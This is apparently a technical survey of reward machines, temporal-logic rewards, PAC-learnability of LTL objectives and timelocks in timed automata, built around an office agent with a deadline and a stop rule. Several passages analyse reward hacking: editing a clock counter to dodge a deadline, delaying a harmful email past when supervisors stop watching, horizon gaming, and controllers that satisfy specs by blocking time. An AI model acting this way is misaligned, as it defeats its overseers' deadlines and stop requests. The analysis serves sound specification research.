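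The original 2018 algorithm kept a separate Q-function for each machine state and updated all of them after each transition. The later version keeps a single Q-function that takes the machine state as an input. With a table of values, the two behave identically. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that the later version converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof assumes that the environment's probabilities don't depend on the machine's state. That assumption would fail if, for example, a colleague who could see the countdown approved reports faster at step 9 than at step 2, unless the environment's state included the countdown.

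Counterfactual experience helped most where rewards were rare. In one experiment, a simulated cheetah-like robot had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points as many times as possible. With counterfactual experience, it averaged 9 laps by the end of training, compared with about 6 for a method that learned each leg of the trip separately. The same learning algorithm without either technique was no better than random after 30 million steps. But counterfactual experience was unreliable on another task, in which the robot had to pass a series of markers and received its main reward only at the last one. The rewards the machine would have given from other states don't help much if the robot hardly ever gets near the last marker.

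Counterfactual experience also adds computation, because each real action leads to one update per machine state. A one-day deadline counted in seconds would require 86,400 updates per action.

### Timed reward machines

Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *About Time*, replace the counting states with clocks, as in a timed automaton. A timed reward machine is a tuple (U, u₀, F, Δᵤ, Δᵣ) with a set of clocks X:

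- U, u₀ and F are the machine states, the initial state and the terminal states.
- Each transition in Δᵤ has a starting state, a set of propositions, a guard, a set of clocks to reset, and a next state.
- Δᵣ contains two kinds of reward. Transition rewards are lump sums, and state rewards build up while the agent waits. A negative state reward is a cost of waiting.

The guards on transitions with the same starting state and propositions may not overlap, so the machine always knows which transition to take.

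For the report deadline, the designer can reuse the three-state timed automaton with its single clock y, and give a reward of 1 for the move from Writing to Done and 0 for the move to Failed. To change the deadline to 86,400, the designer only has to change the number in the guards.

The agent's actions also change. Each is now a pair (d, a), which means "wait for d units of time, then do a". Doing a takes one unit, so the clocks advance by d + 1. If the agent waits 4 units and then sends the report, y goes up by 5.

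For a run in which the agent makes its i-th decision at time tᵢ, the discounted return is

G = Σ γ^tᵢ × (transition reward + state reward during the wait).

With digital clocks, which take only whole-number values, waiting d units at a rate of c per unit contributes c(1 + γ + … + γ^(d−1)). With real-time clocks, d can be any real number of units up to a fixed maximum, and the sum becomes the integral of cγ^t from 0 to d.

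Roy and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves from s₀ to s₁, s₂ and s₃. It earns 5 for reaching s₁ and 10 for reaching s₃. Waiting costs 2 per unit in s₀, 1 in s₁ and 4 in s₂. Two runs make the same moves and both begin with a wait of 2 units in s₀, but one then waits for a unit in s₁ and the other waits for a unit in s₂. With digital clocks and γ = 0.9, their returns are:

| Part of the run | Waits in s₁ | Waits in s₂ |
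|---|---|---|
| Wait 2 units, move to s₁ | 5 − 2(1 + 0.9) = 1.20 | 5 − 2(1 + 0.9) = 1.20 |
| Move to s₂ | 0.9³ × (0 − 1) = −0.73 | 0 |
| Move to s₃ | 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90 | 0.9⁴ × (10 − 4) = 3.94 |
| Total | about 6.4 | about 5.1 |

Both runs end at time 6. An ordinary reward machine could not distinguish them, because it would receive the same labels in the same order.

In the table, the reward for reaching s₃ is discounted by 0.9⁵ in one run and 0.9⁴ in the other, although the agent arrives at the same time in both. The discounts differ because the formula discounts a reward according to when the agent decides to wait, not when it arrives. If waiting in s₂ also carried a penalty of 1, the run that waits there would return about 7.1 and beat the other run solely because of this convention. Sending the report after waiting 9 units would return 1, the same as sending it immediately. A designer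 who wants the agent to be prompt therefore has to penalize waiting.

### Real-time clocks

Real-time clocks let the agent act between whole-number times. In another of Roy and colleagues' examples, the agent does well only if its initial wait is longer than 0 and shorter than 1. A wait of 0.1 returns about 11.13, while waits of 0 and 1 return about −3.7 and −4.1. The return rises towards 11.3 as the wait gets shorter but never reaches it, because a wait of exactly 0 does not satisfy the guard. So there may be no optimal policy in real time, and a learner can only aim to get close to the limit.

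A table of Q-values cannot have a row for every real number. One fix is to divide each unit of time into κ equal parts. With |X| clocks and a largest constant of M, this gives about (Mκ + 1)^|X| combinations of clock values, which grows quickly as κ increases.

Roy and colleagues instead use the corner-point abstraction. It groups clock values that satisfy the same guards into regions, then records which corner of the region the clocks are near. For a single clock between 2 and 3, the corners are 2 and 3, so the learner distinguishes "just after 2" from "just before 3" and ignores the values in the middle. With two clocks, at 1.2 and 0.5, the region is a triangle with corners (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). Ignoring the middle is reasonable because, when discounting is slight, the return is almost a linear function of the waiting times within a region, and a linear function takes its extreme values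 at corners. Roy and colleagues prove that Q-learning on this finite model gets arbitrarily close to the best return if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

### What the experiments tested

Roy and colleagues used two standard environments. In Taxi, which has 500 states, a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. In Frozen Lake, which has 64 states, an agent crosses ice with ten holes, and each move succeeds with probability 0.8. They added time constraints to both, such as a deadline for picking up the passenger or a requirement to move slowly. Each experiment ran for up to 300,000 steps with γ = 0.999, and they averaged the results over 10 runs.

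Learning was feasible because the agent visited only a small part of each product:

| Environment and clocks | States in the product | States explored | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, digital | 127,500 | 910 | 50 seconds |
| Taxi, real-time | 23,358,000 | 2,990 | 84 seconds |
| Frozen Lake, digital | 13,056 | 1,693 | 40 seconds |
| Frozen Lake, real-time | 2,242,368 | 5,763 | 85 seconds |

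Clocks make the machine smaller but not the learning problem. The clock now keeps the count that the machine's states kept before, so for the report deadline, the learner still has to distinguish the clock values 0 to 10 and "more than 10".

Counterfactual experience helped here too. Roy and colleagues extended it to cover other clock values and waiting times, using only clock values near the real one to keep the number of counterfactual experiences manageable. This gave significantly higher returns and shorter episodes in both environments. The corner-point abstraction often did better than digital clocks on tasks that required long or precise waits.

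They also compared their method with two baselines, and neither comparison isolates the value of clocks. The agent with a timed reward machine earned more reward than the agent with an ordinary one, but the second agent had no waiting actions, so it could not do what the task required. An ordinary machine with counting states and a "wait one step" action would have been a fairer baseline.

The other baseline was a timed automaton that gave a reward of 1 for completing the whole task and 0 otherwise. The taxi had to pick up the passenger after at least 12 time units, reach a green zone within the next 15, and drop the passenger off within 15 more. The agent did not reliably learn to meet all three constraints with the automaton, but it did with a timed reward machine that also rewarded each stage. Both versions had the same clocks and guards, so the difference came from the intermediate rewards.

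### Where the time comes from

In Roy and colleagues' model, time passes only when the agent chooses to wait or takes an action, which lasts one fixed unit. The machine adds d + 1 to each clock after every decision, so the clocks are correct by construction. No action can take longer than expected or change a clock except through the resets that the designer wrote. These assumptions are fine for a taxi on a grid, but an office agent may start a command without knowing whether it will take a second or an hour, and if the clock is a number in a file, the agent may be able to edit it.

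*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent controls how long its actions take. It uses a semi-Markov decision process, in which the agent chooses an action a in state s and the environment determines how long it takes, with probability P(s′, τ′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after an elapsed time of τ′. The agent can miss a deadline because an action happens to take too long, so it has to learn to leave spare time.

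However, the machine still receives the true elapsed time. In both models, the clock reading and the real time are the same variable, so neither can describe an agent that turns the clock back from 9 to 2. A designer could model this by including the clock in the environment's state, with true time as a separate variable and actions that change the clock without changing true time. The reward would then depend on whether the machine reads the clock or true time. If it reads the clock, an optimal policy may well involve editing the clock, and a learning algorithm that finds this policy has worked correctly. The labels have the same weakness, since the machine uses whatever labels the labelling function outputs.

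### Rewards for partial success

If an agent gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, it has nothing to learn from until it first succeeds, which may take a very long time. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) gives partial credit instead. Its labelling function assigns each proposition a value between 0 and 1, such as how upright a pole is. These values combine in the same way as robustness scores in signal temporal logic, except that "not" turns a value v into 1 − v. The resulting quantitative reward monitor stores the highest and lowest values so far in registers so that it can evaluate F and G. At every step, the reward is the formula's current value multiplied by a weight. If the agent violates a safety formula, the reward stays at a fixed value of zero or less for the rest of the run, whatever else the agent achieves.

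They compared this with a true-or-false monitor and with handwritten rewards in 12 environments, measuring task completion averaged over training. Some of the results were:

| Environment | True-or-false monitor | Quantitative monitor | Handwritten reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) | 4.8% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| Pendulum | 45.0% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
| Taxi | 46.5% | 52.8% | 71.2% |
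| Frozen Lake | 62.2% | 59.0% | 58.9% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 52.0% | 53.2% | 50.2% |

The quantitative monitor beat the true-or-false monitor in 11 of the 12 environments, and the handwritten reward beat the quantitative monitor in 9. The quantitative monitor's large improvement on Acrobot is partly due to a different specification. The true-or-false version gave reaching the goal a weight of 10, while the quantitative version gave it a weight of 50 and also rewarded speed, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from partial credit.

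These monitors have no operator for "within t steps", which Adalat and Belardinelli leave to future work. Partial credit can also give an agent more reward for missing a deadline than for meeting it. Suppose the value of "filed" is the fraction of the report in the outbox, and the reward at each of steps 1 to 10 is the value of F filed. An agent that sends nine of the ten sections at step 1 and never sends the last one misses the deadline but receives a total of 10 × 0.9 = 9. An agent that meets the deadline by sending the complete report at step 10 receives 1.

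Signal temporal logic can also give partial credit, because its robustness score measures how far a run is from breaking or satisfying a formula. The score depends on the whole run, so it may not exist yet when the learner needs a reward. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) instead computes an interval that must contain the final score. Suppose an agent's power must drop below 1 watt within 3 seconds of a stop request. If the lowest power in the first second is 5 watts, the final score will be between −4 (if the power never goes lower) and 1 (if it drops to zero).

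Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, in *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications*, instead compute robustness over short windows of the run. One of their tasks was to balance a pole on a cart, where the usual reward is 1 for every step on which the pole is up and the cart is on the track. They point out that an agent can exploit this reward by letting the cart drift slowly, because the episode ends before the cart reaches the edge. This is a simple case of horizon gaming. Their formula requires the cart to stay near the centre and to repeatedly slow almost to a stop. The agent trained with it learned to balance the pole for longer early in training. But the episodes lasted at most 500 steps, so the balancing times don't show whether the cart would have stayed on the track afterwards.

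Bozkurt and colleagues avoid robustness as a reward for two reasons. Robustness depends on the history of the run, so the learner would need to remember a long stretch of past states. A policy can also have high average robustness and still fail often. One that scores 10 on a fifth of its runs and −1 on the rest averages 1.2, though it breaks the specification 80% of the time. Its average is still much higher than that of a policy that always scores 0.1 and never breaks the specification.

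Bozkurt and colleagues instead build a reward machine from the formula, using an automaton that can split into copies, each with its own clock. For the stop rule, every request starts a new copy with a 3-second limit, and all the copies have to succeed. The policy takes the list of copies and their clock values as input. They show that a policy that earns the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the specification with probability 1. In their simulations, policies trained on this reward met long specifications more often than policies trained on robustness.

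### When discounting disagrees with the deadline

Even if the machine and its clock are correct, discounting can make a worse policy look better. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 if the office agent files the report by step 10, and γ = 0.9. A hasty policy tries to file at step 1, which works with probability 0.6 and otherwise permanently corrupts the report. A careful policy always files at step 10.

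| Policy | Probability of meeting the deadline | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Careful | 1 | 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 |

Under the specification, the careful policy is better, but the learner will choose the hasty one. The ranking is correct when γ is above about 0.945. If the deadline were 1,000 steps and the careful policy used all of them, γ would have to be above about 0.9995, so a value that works for one deadline may fail for a longer one.

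For a fixed deadline, the simplest solution is to set γ to 1. The return then equals the probability of meeting the deadline, and it can't grow without limit because the machine stops by step 10. This approach doesn't carry over directly to formulas about infinite runs, where the total reward may be infinite. Some researchers have proposed logics that build discounting into the formula.

Discounting also shrinks penalties for late harm. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 that arrives with the 50th reward counts for only about 0.57 at the start of the run. Setting γ to 1 would restore its full weight only if the machine were still running. The machine for the report deadline stops at step 10 at the latest and gives no reward afterwards, so an email the agent schedules for step 50 has no effect on its return at any discount factor.

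## What has been proved about learning from temporal logic

For ordinary discounted rewards, some algorithms guarantee that the learned policy will probably be close to the best possible after a number of trials that the designer can calculate in advance. Yang and colleagues proved that the only LTL formulas that allow this kind of guarantee are finitary ones. A formula is finitary if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it holds. A single deadline is finitary, but "always stop within 3 steps of a request" is not.

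### The guarantee

The guarantee goes by the name of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The designer picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The learner samples N transitions from an environment whose probabilities it doesn't know, then outputs a policy. The requirement is

P(V(learned policy) ≥ V* − ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where V is the probability that a policy's run satisfies the formula, and V* is the highest such probability that any policy can reach. Suppose ε = 0.05, δ = 0.1, and the best possible policy files the report on time in 98% of runs. Then the learner must have at least a 90% chance of producing a policy that files on time in at least 93% of runs.

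N can depend on the formula, and it can grow polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. It can't depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them. The same N has to work for every MDP of a given size and every labelling function.

Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary. Formulas that aren't finitary can't be PAC-learned even by a learner that can jump to any state and try any action there, and whose policy can remember the whole run, so better exploration or more memory doesn't help.

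### Two offices that look the same

The proof uses a pair of environments that a learner can't tell apart. In an office version, the agent can submit its report through portal A or portal B. Most attempts time out and change nothing, but with a small probability p, an attempt permanently files or deletes the report, depending on the portal. Portal A files the report in one office and deletes it in the other, and portal B does the reverse.

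The formula F filed sets no deadline. An agent that keeps using the right portal files the report with probability 1, however small p is, while an agent that keeps using the wrong one never files it. The agent can learn which portal is right only from a permanent result, and its chance of seeing one in N attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Until it sees one, the agent can only guess. Any policy's chances of success in the two offices add up to 1, because whatever files the report in one office deletes it in the other. For ε below 1/2, a policy can therefore be near-optimal in at most one of them. So in at least one office, a learner that has seen nothing fails at least half the time. This requires ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, or

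N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

| p | Chance of a permanent result in 1,000 attempts | Minimum N for δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% | 161 |
| 0.001 | 63% | 1,609 |
| 0.00001 | 1% | About 161,000 |

Whatever N the designer chooses, some value of p is small enough to make it inadequate.

Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary. For each one, they find a sequence of labels that gives one verdict if a run repeats it forever, but after any number of repetitions the run can still continue differently and get the opposite verdict. For the stop rule, the sequence could be ordinary work with no stop requests. Repeating it forever satisfies the rule, but ignoring a request after any number of repetitions violates it. Using these labels in the two environments makes the formula as hard to learn as F filed.

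### Why a deadline helps

If the agent has 10 steps, the formula becomes F[0,10] filed. The agent then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10, which is at most 10p, at the right portal, and still never succeeds at the wrong one. A wrong guess therefore lowers the probability of success by at most 10p, which is about 1 percentage point for p = 0.001 and 0.01 percentage points for p = 0.00001.

With ε = δ = 0.1, 153 attempts are enough for every value of p. If p is below about 0.0105, the loss from a wrong guess is less than 0.1, so either portal is acceptable. If p is higher, 153 attempts reveal the right portal at least 80% of the time, and tossing a coin in the remaining cases raises the chance of choosing correctly to at least 90%.

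The guarantee compares the agent with the best available policy, so the agent can satisfy it and still miss the deadline. When p is tiny, both the agent and the best policy nearly always miss it. With p = 0.001, even the best policy files the report on time in only 1% of runs.

For finitary formulas in general, Yang and colleagues build the usual product of automaton and MDP, then apply a known algorithm for problems with a fixed horizon H. Leaving out some logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is at most proportional to

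(|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε) log(1/δ),

where |S| counts the states of the product and |A| the actions. Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the first term by 1,000 and the second by 10,000, even before the automaton gains any states. This is only an upper bound, so a learner may need far fewer samples, but a guarantee for a long deadline can still be too expensive to use.

### What the guarantee covers

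The stop rule is harder to learn because it applies forever. Suppose the office agent can listen for stop requests through either of two message services. One never fails, while the other has probability p of breaking permanently at each step, after which the agent ignores every request. The two look identical until the faulty one breaks. If people keep making requests, an agent that relies on the faulty service will eventually ignore one, so its probability of satisfying the rule is 0.

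To get a guarantee, the designer has to bound the whole run as well as the response time. Writing G[0,10] for "at every step from 0 to 10", the bounded rule is

G[0,10](stop_request → F[0,3] off).

The bounded rule covers requests up to step 10, and every run has either satisfied or violated it by step 13. With p = 0.001, the faulty service breaks by then in about 1% of runs. For ε = 0.05, a learner can therefore meet the guarantee with a policy that uses either service. Over 10,000 steps, however, the faulty service breaks with a probability above 99.99%, so a policy with a valid guarantee for the bounded rule can still be almost certain to ignore stop requests later.

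| Rule | PAC-learnable? | A learnable version | What that version leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| F[0,10] filed | Yes | The same formula | Everything after step 10 |
| G(stop_request → F[0,3] off) | No | The rule for requests up to step 10 | Requests from step 11 onwards |
| F[0,11] G off | No | Off at every step from 11 to 20 | Waking at step 21 |

The designer can end the run at step 1,000 or step 1,000,000, though a later end requires more samples. The formula must still have a last step, and the guarantee doesn't cover anything after it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reports that many researchers work with restricted, finite variants of LTL because infinite-horizon properties are difficult to learn.

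### Experiments

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the performance of existing algorithms depends on the unknown probabilities as the theorem predicts. They built 15 learners by combining five ways of turning LTL into rewards with three standard learning algorithms. One task was the abstract version of the portal problem, with five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and between 10 and 100,000 samples. The other was a grid on which the agent often fails to move and some cells trap it forever. They trained repeatedly in each setting and recorded how often the policy came within 0.1 of the best.

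In the portal problem, this share rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples increased, but the rise took more samples when p was smaller. Yang and colleagues describe the growth in required samples as exponential, though their lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p. The other combinations of learner and task gave similar results. Both tasks involve traps, so the experiments don't show how often learners would have trouble in more ordinary environments.

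Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues proved the main results in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They showed that a learner using their method's rewards and discount factors converges to a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. This is consistent with the theorem, because the learner converges eventually but nobody can tell from the number of samples alone whether it has done so.

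### Limits on translating formulas into rewards

Discounting can favour a faster policy over a slower one that is more likely to succeed. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that when the task is to reach a goal eventually, no choice of discounted rewards avoids this kind of mistake in every environment.

Suppose the agent can file the report by a quick route or a slow one. The quick route succeeds immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses the report. The slow route succeeds with probability r at each step, so it is certain to succeed eventually. If filing earns a reward of 1, the slow route's discounted return is r/(1 − γ(1 − r)).

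| γ | r | Return of quick route | Return of slow route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

Raising γ fixes the problem for one value of r, but a smaller r brings it back, and the designer doesn't know r. Alur and colleagues' proof covers any reward machine, and even rewards that depend on the entire history of the run.

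Another option is to maximise the long-run average reward per step. If the agent earns 1 at every step after it files the report, its average tends to 1 if it ever files and stays at 0 otherwise. Alur and colleagues show that this works for reaching a goal and for staying safe. But no single reward machine that uses averages works in every environment for G F p, which requires p to keep recurring, however rarely. The average reward can't be independent of how often p recurs and still be lower for runs in which p stops.

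Some translations preserve the best policy if a parameter, such as the discount factor, is close enough to 1. How close depends on the transition probabilities, so in practice people pick a large default value. Alur and colleagues also proved, independently of Yang and colleagues, that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications as a class. Their proof needs only one unlearnable safety formula, whereas Yang and colleagues' theorem determines whether a PAC algorithm exists for each LTL formula separately.

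Rewards without memory can also lead an agent to the wrong choice whatever the size of the penalty. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent that must reach a goal without ever touching a bad state. One route always passes through a bad state once. The other avoids bad states with probability 1 − p, but otherwise traps the agent in one forever. The second route is better because only it can succeed. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a reward of 1 for the goal, a penalty of more than 0.16 for each step in a bad state makes the agent choose this route when p = 0.1. When p = 0.3, no penalty works. A trapped agent is penalized at every step, which adds up to five penalties after discounting, so the second route incurs 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 penalties on average, compared with one on the first route.

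### Objectives that fade with time

One way around the theorem is to choose an objective in which distant steps matter less. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, give a general condition for this to work. An objective assigns a score to each infinite run, and it is uniformly continuous if for every ε there is a horizon H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. The learner can then treat the task as one that lasts H steps. For a reward machine with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps changes the total by less than 0.01.

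An LTL formula gives every run a score of 0 or 1, so two scores within 0.5 of each other are equal. The formula therefore meets the condition exactly when it is finitary.

The condition covers discounted reward machines, Bozkurt and Wang's objective at fixed discount factors, and geometric LTL (described below). If a computer can also calculate the score to any accuracy, the learner needs only a finite amount of computation. The condition is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues construct a learnable objective that does not meet it, but they know of no earlier objective like it.

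Littman and colleagues introduced geometric LTL, which gives each operator a random time window. The window stays open at each step with probability μ, so with μ = 0.9 it lasts 10 steps on average. "Always" then means "until the window closes". If a message service breaks with probability x at each step, the probability that it works throughout the window is about (1 − μ)/(1 − μ + x), which is 0.99 for μ = 0.9 and x = 0.001. Under ordinary LTL, the probability that the same service always works is 0, because it eventually breaks.

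A random window is a poor substitute for a deadline, though. With μ = 0.9, the window has a 35% chance of still being open after 10 steps, so a late report may count. The window may also close before an on-time report arrives.

**Discounted LTL** gives a run partial credit depending on when events happen. "Eventually p" scores λⁿ if p first becomes true at step n. "Always p" scores 1 − λⁿ if p first becomes false at step n, and 1 if p never becomes false. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) proved in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that a PAC algorithm exists for this logic. It uses only the first log ε/log λ steps, or 299 steps for λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05.

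As with discounted rewards, this makes late violations cheap. Take the rule "never email all the clients", with λ = 0.9:

| When the agent sends the email | Score |
|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 |
| Step 10 | 0.65 |
| Step 50 | 0.995 |
| Never | 1 |

An agent that schedules the email for step 50 gets almost the maximum score. If a violation is unavoidable, the highest-scoring policy delays it as long as possible. That incentive may suit a machine that will eventually wear out, but it is a bad one for an agent whose supervisors stop watching at step 10.

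Discounting also changes the meaning of a formula. In ordinary LTL, "always working, and eventually not working" is a contradiction, but with λ = 0.99, the best policy is to work for about 69 steps and then stop, which scores about 0.5.

If every operator has the same discount factor, Alur and colleagues can build a reward machine whose total discounted reward equals the formula's score. If the factors differ, the best policy may need unlimited memory. They also criticise geometric LTL because its meaning is unclear when operators are nested.

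### Knowing more about the environment

Another approach keeps the ordinary meaning of LTL and makes an assumption about the environment. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, assume that the designer knows roughly how long a run takes to settle into its permanent pattern. They measure this by the ε-recurrence time. Under a fixed policy, this is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of length T enters a set of states it will never leave and visits each of them twice. Every state in the set must be reachable from every other. For an MDP, the ε-recurrence time is the largest such T over all policies that depend only on the current state.

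Given T, their algorithm learns any LTL formula from a number of samples polynomial in T and the usual parameters. It treats any action it hasn't tried often enough as if it led straight to success. The current best policy therefore keeps trying those actions until every action it is likely to use within T steps is well tested.

In the portal problem with p = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, T is about 2,300. A designer who knows only the smallest transition probability, p_min, can use a general bound from Perez and colleagues:

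T ≤ 2|S| log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

For the three states of the portal problem, this comes to about 18 billion. Even a value for p_min may be hard to justify. Someone who writes a simulator can find it in the code. But for an office that runs software written by other people, claiming that p_min is 0.001 means ruling out every event with a probability between 0 and 0.001, and no finite amount of testing can do that.

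Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger's algorithm has a weaker guarantee. It runs for a set time and outputs a bound on how far its policy might be from the best. This bound can be 1, which gives no information about how good the policy is.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that p_min is known. At stage k, its algorithm uses 1/2^k as a trial lower bound on p_min and as the value of both ε and δ. If p_min is really 0.00001, the bound is correct from stage 17 onwards. Eventually ε also falls below the gap between the best policies and the next best, so any policy within ε of the best is itself optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and every policy the algorithm outputs after some stage is optimal.

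They prove this for reaching a goal, and other researchers have shown how to reduce LTL formulas to that problem. In tests on standard benchmarks, optimal policies appeared quickly. The result is stronger than a 2025 guarantee from Majumdar and colleagues, which bounds the learner's regret but allows infinitely many non-optimal policies. But the stage at which the policies become optimal depends on the unknown probabilities. A designer who ends training at stage 10 can't tell whether training has reached that point, so the 2026 result doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem.

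### Correct labels and a correct clock

All of these results take the labelling function as given. If the label "filed" is true of an empty document, an agent can fulfil the guarantee by filing empty documents. Whether the propositions suit the task is a separate question, which *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) studies for robots. It gives conditions under which propositions tied to a robot's interactions with its environment are enough to express a particular task.

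The theorems also assume a correct clock, since F[0,10] counts the actual transitions of the MDP. Suppose the monitor reads a counter in a file, and the label "late" becomes true when the counter passes 10. The deadline is then ¬late U filed. If the agent can hold the counter at 2, no fixed number of actual steps is always enough to decide this formula. It is therefore no longer finitary or, by Yang and colleagues' theorem, PAC-learnable in an unconstrained environment.

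The designer could make it learnable again by ending every run after 20 true steps, but meeting the guarantee might then require resetting the counter. Suppose the best honest policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.8, and a policy that resets the counter always satisfies it. With ε = 0.05, the learned policy must reach at least 0.95, which no honest policy can do. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner will therefore produce a policy that resets the counter in some of its runs. A designer who has a reliable count of true steps should use it for the deadline too.

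## Proofs that a specification can be met by stopping time or breaking an assumption

A monitor can report a missed deadline only after its clock passes the deadline. This works when time advances in whole steps, because an agent that keeps acting soon reaches step 11. In dense time, an agent can act forever without passing the deadline. Suppose the office agent has an unfinished report at time 9. It edits one sentence after 1/2 a unit of time, another after 1/4, another after 1/8, and so on. After n edits the clock reads 10 − 1/2ⁿ, which is always less than 10.

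The automaton for the report deadline moves to Failed only when its clock passes 10, which never happens on this run, so it stays in Writing forever. The formula F[0,10] filed is false on this run because the report is never filed. But the usual check is whether the automaton can reach Failed, and on this run it can't.

No real agent can make infinitely many edits in one unit of time, but the mathematical models allow such runs, so a proof about a model can depend on them.

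### Models in which time stops

Time diverges in a run if the delays add up to infinity, and converges if they add up to a finite number. A run is Zeno if time converges even though infinitely many actions occur. *Timed Games with Bounded Window Parity Objectives* (Main, Randour and Sproston, 2022) explains that analysts traditionally ignore runs in which time converges, because they are unrealistic. Ignoring them is reasonable as long as the model can always continue in a way that lets time diverge.

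A timelock is a state from which time converges in every run, and a designer can easily create one by accident. Timed automata may have invariants, which are conditions that must hold while the automaton stays in a state. Suppose a designer models the stop rule by giving the Waiting state the invariant x ≤ 3 as the deadline for switching off. A request then arrives just as the agent starts a command that lasts 5 units. The agent cannot switch off at x = 3, and the invariant does not let the automaton wait any longer, so time in the model stops. The automaton moves to Failed only if x passes 3, so a search for runs that reach Failed finds none, and the agent appears to obey the stop rule.

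*How to stop time stopping* (Bowman and Gomez, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of timelock. In a time-actionlock, such as the one above, no action can occur and no time can pass. In a zeno-timelock, actions continue but time cannot pass a certain point. The stop rule would produce a zeno-timelock if the agent could write to a log while the command was running, because it could then make infinitely many log entries at x = 3.

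A timelock in one component stops time for the whole model, because time must pass in all components together. Bowman and Gomez warn that a tool may therefore confirm a safety property only because a timelock keeps the model from reaching an error. A physical system cannot stop time, so the error may occur once the system is built. Most verification results, including those for safety properties, are therefore correct only for models without timelocks.

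Their case study models the protocol that lets computers share an Ethernet cable. A station listens before it transmits, but a signal takes 26 microseconds to cross the cable, so a second station can start transmitting up to 26 microseconds after the first, before detecting the first signal. The two messages then collide, and a warning takes up to another 26 microseconds to reach the first station, so it may arrive as late as 52 microseconds after that station started. In the model, the station could accept the warning only during the first 26 microseconds after it started. If the warning came later, the station could not accept it and the cable could not hold it indefinitely, so time in the model stopped.

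Uppaal, a widely used tool for checking timed automata, found no deadlock in this model. Its test checks for states in which no action is possible. Here an action was always possible, because the station could notify the software above it infinitely often, in no time, that a transmission was in progress. Bowman and Gomez's tests picked out 12 suspicious loops and showed that two of them contained zeno-timelocks. Changing 26 to 52 in the stations' guards removed the problem.

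### Checking that time can pass

The test that needs the least computation, proposed by Tripakis, checks only the loops in each automaton. A loop passes if it resets some clock and has a guard that requires the same clock to reach a positive whole number. Each trip round the loop then takes at least one unit of time, so no run can go round it infinitely often in a finite time. If every loop in every component passes, the model has no zeno-timelocks. Bowman and Gomez show that when two components have to act together, it is enough for one loop in each matching pair to pass. A loop that fails may still be harmless, so it needs further checking.

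A designer can also add a small test automaton to a Uppaal model. The automaton's clock t resets whenever it reaches 1, and the designer checks that t = 0 always leads to t = 1. This test is too strict because it requires time to advance in every continuation of a run. A model is free of timelocks if every reachable state has at least one continuation in which a unit of time passes. The tool Kronos can check this exact condition, but doing so takes a lot of computation. Bowman and Gomez found an exact test for zeno-timelocks that takes less computation because it only checks whether the model can reach certain states. It works if invariants set only upper limits and clocks reset only to zero.

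Another approach is to change the modelling language so that time-actionlocks cannot occur. In one of Bowman and Gomez's examples, the philosopher Aristotle must pick up a fork within 10 time units or starve, but no fork is free until time 15. In ordinary timed automata, time stops at 10 for the whole system. In timed automata with deadlines, a deadline can force an action only if the action is possible, so Aristotle starves and time continues. With the same change, the clock in the stop rule could pass 3, and the check would find the violation.

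### Controllers that win by blocking time

Designers also use software to build controllers from specifications. Flaws in a model are more dangerous in this case, because the software searches over all possible controllers and may well return one that depends on a flaw.

Researchers often describe the search as a timed game between a controller and its environment. In *The Element of Surprise in Timed Games* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2003), each player chooses a delay and an action in every round, without seeing the other's choice. A player may also choose to wait without acting. The move with the shorter delay takes effect, and if the delays are equal, either move may. A winning strategy for the controller is one that wins whatever the environment does.

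Suppose the controller has to stay in a set of safe states, and the environment can force it out after 4 units of time. In every round, the controller could propose a delay of 0 and no action. Its move would always take effect first, so the 4 units would never pass and the controller would stay safe forever.

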